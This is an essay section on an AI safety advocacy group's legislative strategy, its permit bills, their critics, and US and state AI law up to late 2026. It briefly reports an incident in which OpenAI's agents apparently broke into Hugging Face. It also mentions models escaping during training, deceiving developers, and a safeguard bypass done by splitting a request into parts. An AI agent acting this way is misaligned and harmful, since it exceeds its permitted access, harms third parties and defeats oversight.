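### Waiting for a warning shot

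In the advocacy post, Green-Lowe estimated that even a bill with passionate support from both parties would need at least six to nine months in Congress. A federal agency would then have to hire staff, write the rules and give companies time to comply. He thought effective rules might have been in place by October 2027 if such a bill had existed in May 2025. But advocates had no such support, and he estimated that building a mass movement would take about three years and push the date to 2030.

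He thought the deadline for regulation would come before superintelligence, because rules had to be in place while AI companies were still weak enough for the US government to make them obey. He doubted that the government could credibly threaten a company that had automated much of the workforce or whose software helped command American weapons. He also did not think waiting would make the technology easier to regulate, since the next wave of AI was likely to arrive before anyone had adapted to the last.

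Green-Lowe did not expect this reasoning alone to move lawmakers. He was counting mainly on a warning shot, an AI disaster bad enough to change their minds but small enough for normal government to continue. His precedents were three crises that made previously implausible policies possible: the September 11 attacks, which led to the PATRIOT Act; the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Dodd-Frank Act; and the Covid pandemic, which led to record public welfare payments.

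He believed AI safety advocates had already wasted one such opening. Warnings from Sam Altman and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio alarmed Congress in spring 2023, but the movement had no concrete proposal and no network in Washington to promote one. CAIP's job was to have both ready the next time. In a comment under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, he called this preparation CAIP's main strategy.

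This plan fits badly with his shortest timelines. If superintelligence was coming in 2027 or 2028, his optimistic schedule for a law barely met that deadline and his realistic one missed it. A crisis could have sped up the vote, but by his figures about 20 of the 29 months in the optimistic schedule came after Congress had acted. He also conceded that advocates were many years from having enough power to set Congress's agenda, if they could get it at all. A commenter on the post liked the idea of preparing for a crisis, "as long as there's time", and noted that people who think time is short will be tempted to go through the president instead. Green-Lowe replied that President Biden's executive order on AI would have reduced the risk only slightly and had made it harder to win over Congress.

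He still had a sound reason to prepare a bill. The work would have little value if superintelligence came before any law could take effect, but it could matter a great deal if progress was slower or a warning shot came early, and he thought even a small chance of preventing disaster was worth the money. His strategy therefore relied mainly on the slower future in which, as the title of his essay put it, there was "barely enough time".

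The July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may have been the warning shot. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK government's AI Security Institute, called it one. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that Representative Greg Casar quickly demanded mandatory independent safety testing. This was close to what CAIP had wanted. In a later letter from his office, Casar told OpenAI that its answers to his questions were insufficient. But weeks before the incident, President Trump had signed an order that invited companies to submit models for voluntary testing and expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing or permits.

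One incident is a weak test of the theory, and this one was far milder than the disasters Green-Lowe had used as models. The incident did expose a practical weakness in his plan, which depended on an organisation surviving until the crisis came. CAIP had run out of money about a year earlier, so its lobbyists were no longer visiting congressional offices when members started looking for a bill.

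## The permit bill that followed, and the objections to it

The bill that CAIP's lobbyists took to Congress changed considerably. In October 2023, CAIP wanted the government to license the development of advanced AI. By April 2025, it wanted private auditors to examine a model before release and a small federal office to check the auditors' work. Throughout, its central demand was that developers of the most dangerous systems get the government's permission.

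### From licenses to private auditors

In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a one-page framework under which companies would need a license to develop models like GPT-4. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) endorsed the idea and proposed a registry of high-performance AI chips and a "fast-track" form for systems that clearly posed no catastrophic risk. It also proposed strict liability for any AI that caused more than $100 million in damage, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

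The two senators never turned their framework into a bill, and CAIP wrote its own bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (RAAIA), which it posted in March 2024. Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presented the bill as matching one part of the action plan by Gladstone AI, the contractor whose warnings Green-Lowe relayed in The Hill that month. At the formal launch in April, Green-Lowe argued that private companies lacked the right incentives to deal with the risk themselves, as reported in Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

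In *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz went through RAAIA section by section. The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers. Systems trained with fewer than 10^24 calculations would at first count as low-concern and face no restrictions. Developers of medium-concern systems would have to register their training plans, test for new abilities every month, and stop training if a system scored 80% on any of the specified benchmarks. A high-concern system would need four separate permits: for the hardware, the training, possession of the model weights, and deployment. Panels of three randomly chosen human judges at a new federal agency would rule on each application within 60 days, and a rejected developer could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

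The agency would have a year to define the top tier, "extremely high-concern" systems. It was to consider, among other things, whether a developer had mathematical proof that its system was aligned. Mowshowitz thought no such system could currently pass, so this tier would amount to a ban.

The Responsible AI Act (RAIA) replaced this system in April 2025. Green-Lowe described it as more Republican-friendly, with a bigger role for private auditors and less bureaucracy and administrative law.

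| | CAIP's position, 2023 | RAAIA, 2024 | RAIA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needed permission | Developers of models like GPT-4 | Developers of high-concern systems | Developers of general-purpose systems who spend at least $1 billion on training |
| What they needed it for | Development | Hardware, training, weights and deployment | Deployment |
| Who decided | An independent oversight body | Panels of judges at a new agency | A new agency, after a private audit |

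The $1 billion exemption made the bill much easier to defend, since no startup or university would come near that amount. But it is hard to reconcile with CAIP's own advice from 2023 that thresholds must adapt as algorithms become more efficient, because a model's abilities are what matter. If training gets cheaper, a model with the same dangerous abilities can fall below a fixed dollar threshold.

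### One model's path to a permit

Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion training a general-purpose model that writes software and helps with biology research. RAIA would cover the model because it is expensive and has broad uses. Before releasing it, the company would need an independent auditor to confirm that its safeguards were adequate to prevent a catastrophe. The auditor might find that the model refuses to help design a pathogen when a user asks directly, but helps when the user splits the request into harmless-looking parts. The company fixes the problem, and the auditor certifies the model.

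The file then goes to the new Frontier AI Administration, which checks whether the audit is accurate and complete. Its staff might notice, for example, that the auditor tested an earlier, less capable version of the model than the one the company plans to sell. According to the Center for AI Policy, the agency could require additional safeguards before issuing a permit. If the company satisfied the agency, it would get its permit and could release the model; otherwise the agency could block the release.

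Green-Lowe had seen some companies hire outside evaluators but often give them only a preview model and too little time. The evaluators had little bargaining power because no law required the companies to hire anyone. He expected auditors to speak more freely if a bad or incomplete audit could stop a launch. The agency would still need people who could tell a good audit from a poor one, and RAIA gave it special powers to recruit technical staff quickly and pay them more competitively.

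The 2025 procedure has a gap where his fears were greatest. An intelligence explosion could begin inside a company, with a model that does AI research and that nobody outside ever uses, so a deployment permit would come too late or never be needed. RAAIA had dealt with this more directly. Developers applying for its training permit were to explain how they would keep a model from escaping during training, and when they would halt if its abilities departed from their predictions.

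### What each provision was for

Green-Lowe thought audits would mostly catch accidents in the next few years caused by companies releasing flawed models too early. He wanted liability as well because a company will always know things about its product that the government doesn't. With liability, a company that held a permit would still have a financial incentive to be careful.

RAIA provided for joint and several liability, under which each party responsible for a harm can owe the full damages. Without such a rule, a developer could push risky work onto partners with no money to pay damages. For example, a developer might sell access to a model, and a customer might cause a disaster using a small firm's plug-in that connects the model to laboratory equipment. The small firm would immediately go bankrupt. RAIA also let the federal government sue on the public's behalf, and groups of victims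 sue if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

The hardware rules addressed a different concern, that the government could not order a pause without knowing where the computing power was. The largest data centers would have to know their customers and meet minimum security standards. Wholesalers would have to report when they sold 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. Green-Lowe estimated that a government starting from nothing would need at least several months to hire experts and agree on standards before it could tell any company to stop.

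He intended the emergency powers for a takeover that lasted days or weeks. He also thought they would restrain the government. Officials with no plan might hesitate while they worked out what the law allowed, or panic and nationalise the whole industry over a marginal threat.

These beliefs explain why Green-Lowe was dissatisfied with the Senate bill closest to CAIP's. Mitt Romney and three colleagues introduced it in December 2024. Its contents list, published by the U.S. Congress, includes a new AI safety review office and oversight of frontier models, chips and cloud computing. Green-Lowe complained that the bill covered only the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. It had no provision for a model whose goals conflicted with those of humans, or for AI that upset the global balance of power. An office that tested only for weapons knowledge could approve a model that was good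 at deceiving its developers.

### Why he did not ask for a pause

A permit requirement can seem timid given what Green-Lowe believed about the risks. He agreed that a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better, if governments could enact and enforce it. But when CAIP raised a ban or a pause, congressional staffers stared blankly and soon ended the meeting. When it raised mandatory security audits, they invited CAIP back and introduced it to more senior colleagues. He preferred some progress on a "marginally helpful policy" to none on the best one.

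A reader asked Green-Lowe what would change the staffers' minds. He said he was speculating, but guessed that a moratorium by the United States alone would need protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War, big enough to make headlines on most days for months. He thought a smaller movement might be enough if there were very credible evidence that Britain, the European Union and China would join.

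He also admitted that his bill could not guarantee safety or permanently stop anyone from deploying superintelligence. Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) is much less modest, calling RAIA something like the minimum needed for "a reasonable shot at survival". Both statements can be true, since a necessary measure may be far from sufficient. But a lawmaker who read only CAIP's page would probably have expected more protection than Green-Lowe did. His better argument, for people who favored a pause, was that RAIA would build the staff and records that any later pause required.

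### China

Members of Congress often ask why America should slow down if China won't. Green-Lowe answered that misaligned superintelligence would be a disaster for whichever country built it, because the system would pursue neither American nor Chinese goals. He saw a moderate chance that China recognizes this danger and develops AI carefully, in which case America gains by being careful too. He saw a very small chance both that reckless development still produces an AI that adopts its creators' values and that China is so close behind that a three-week delay for testing loses America the race.

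He gave no figures, but some illustrative ones show how the argument works. Let A be 30%, B 10%, and C 10% if B is true:

A = 30%

B and C = 10% × 10% = 1%

On these numbers, caution is thirty times more likely to be the right choice than the wrong one. This comparison ignores the stakes, but caution would be a mistake only if losing the race were more than thirty times as bad as the disaster that caution prevents. Few people would say a Chinese victory is that much worse than human extinction, so unequal stakes alone do little to weaken his case.

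Its assumption that careful testing works is a bigger weakness. Green-Lowe himself expected his bill to achieve only the easier safety gains. If three weeks of testing lowered the chance of disaster by five percentage points in the world where China is careful, the benefit would be 30% × 5%, or 1.5%, only slightly more than the 1% risk of losing the race. A longer delay could make the risk greater than the benefit. RAAIA allowed 60 days for a single application, nearly three times the delay in his example. If that raised C to 30%, the risk of losing the race would be 3%.

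The result also depends heavily on B. Someone who thinks AI will usually do what its makers want might set B at 80%, which puts the joint chance at 8% even with the short delay. When the odds are this close, the stakes matter again, and a person who fears extinction could still reasonably choose caution. But the argument will not persuade the sort of skeptic Green-Lowe needed to win over, who doubts that misaligned AI is likely.

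He also replied that much of China's progress came from copying American work, so the bill's security rules for data centers would slow China down more than the audits slowed America. He supported binding international agreements and expected them to be easier to reach once America had shown that it took safety seriously.

Those two aims may interfere with each other. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* examines a later proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that also combines restrictions on China with an agreement, which would include testing before release and the option of a joint pause. LawAI argues that the more China expects America to hold it back in the long run, the less reason it has to make a deal, and that America should offer to lift the restrictions in exchange. Green-Lowe did not say whether he would have traded his security rules for a treaty.

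### Critics of the 2024 bill

Mowshowitz wanted something like RAAIA to pass but found a lot wrong with it. He thought the 10^24 threshold was too low and the liability rules about as aggressive as they could sensibly be. His main worry was how much discretion the agency would have. It would score applicants partly on their resources and reputation, so a company could follow every published rule and still not get its permit. Officials might use this power to shut out newcomers or someone they disliked, such as Elon Musk. He could see why CAIP had given the agency this discretion, because a determined company can find its way around almost any fixed set of technical rules, but the discretion made him uncomfortable.

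He also showed the bill to someone with experience in politics outside AI, who called it "a very good v1" but thought it a serious mistake to create a new agency when an existing one could start enforcing the law sooner. RAIA addressed the complaint about the threshold with its $1 billion line but kept the new agency.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, opposed any such bill. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, he wrote that RAAIA would govern everything "from weather forecasting to weapons" and make open-source projects verify and track all their users. He also said the agency's head could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, called the article deeply misleading and answered these three charges.

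Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather-forecasting models. By Mowshowitz's reading, they qualified for a fast-track form of less than two pages. The form is a trivial burden, and Chilson's phrase gives a false impression of the bill, but having to fill it in is not quite an exemption.

His answer on open source is weaker. He said that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither point settles whether developers must track their users. Mowshowitz, who supported strict rules on open source, thought the bill's criteria would make it practically impossible to publish the weights of a high-concern model, because its developer could not trace who used it, prevent people from modifying it or shut it down.

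Green-Lowe, who was responsible for the bill's text, wrote that the emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. But two months is a long time for one official to be able to stop an industry, and with a presidential declaration the powers could last up to a year before Congress had to agree.

Chilson made other criticisms that the short letter did not address. He argued that the agency would be funded by its own fines and fees, which gave it a reason to impose them, and that its head would find it easier to tighten rules than to loosen them. He also objected that selling or even transporting a single covered chip without the right form would be a crime. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson about one clause and wanted it removed. It would let the agency respond to Congress striking down a rule by changing one threshold or penalty by 20% and treating the result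 as a new rule.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would censor speech before it was published. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give this objection some support, even though Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt frontier AI development worldwide. They conclude that limits on releasing open models would be a prior restraint, but also that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints but don't strike down every one. CAIP's permits would have faced a serious lawsuit, but Duffield was too sure that it would succeed.

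### The law by December 2026

In May 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that no federal law required developers to test an AI system, or even to assert that it was safe, before releasing it. Congress has still passed no such law, and the executive order of June 2026 set up only voluntary testing.

In practice, though, companies can no longer release whatever they like. Besides restricting Anthropic's models in June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). By August, ARI (2026) was reporting that the administration regularly blocked releases without specifying its criteria. This is close to the improvised response Green-Lowe had warned about. It also gives officials the kind of discretion Chilson feared, whereas RAAIA would at least have set a deadline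 for decisions and allowed appeals.

Several bills in Congress now contain parts of CAIP's plan. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire independent, government-licensed verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order. Other large developers would only need an auditor to certify that they followed their own safety plans, according to the think tank FAI.

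Under this arrangement the government acts once a verifier has warned of a danger, whereas RAIA would have kept a model off the market until the agency was satisfied. The standard in the text from Rep. Trahan's office is also looser. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could be allowed a larger chance of disaster. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block models and a duty of care for developers, both of which CAIP had asked for.

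Green-Lowe also claimed that the federal government might override state AI safety laws, directly or through political pressure. He doubted that states could stand up to the industry, noting that Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, more than the $20 million budget of the civil division of California's Department of Justice.

He was right about the risk that the federal government would try to override state AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on these laws in 2025. That December the president ordered a task force to challenge them in court. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan described would also override them.

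But none of this has stopped the states so far, and they have done more than he expected. California passed SB 53 in 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three rely on published safety plans rather than permits. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to the California Department of Technology. That is a hundred times the level at which duties start under RAAIA.

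Independent audits, the core of RAIA, were harder to enact. CSIS found that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both the California and New York bills before they became law. Illinois kept it, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A three-year override passed by Congress in 2027 could suspend the Illinois law before the first audit is due.
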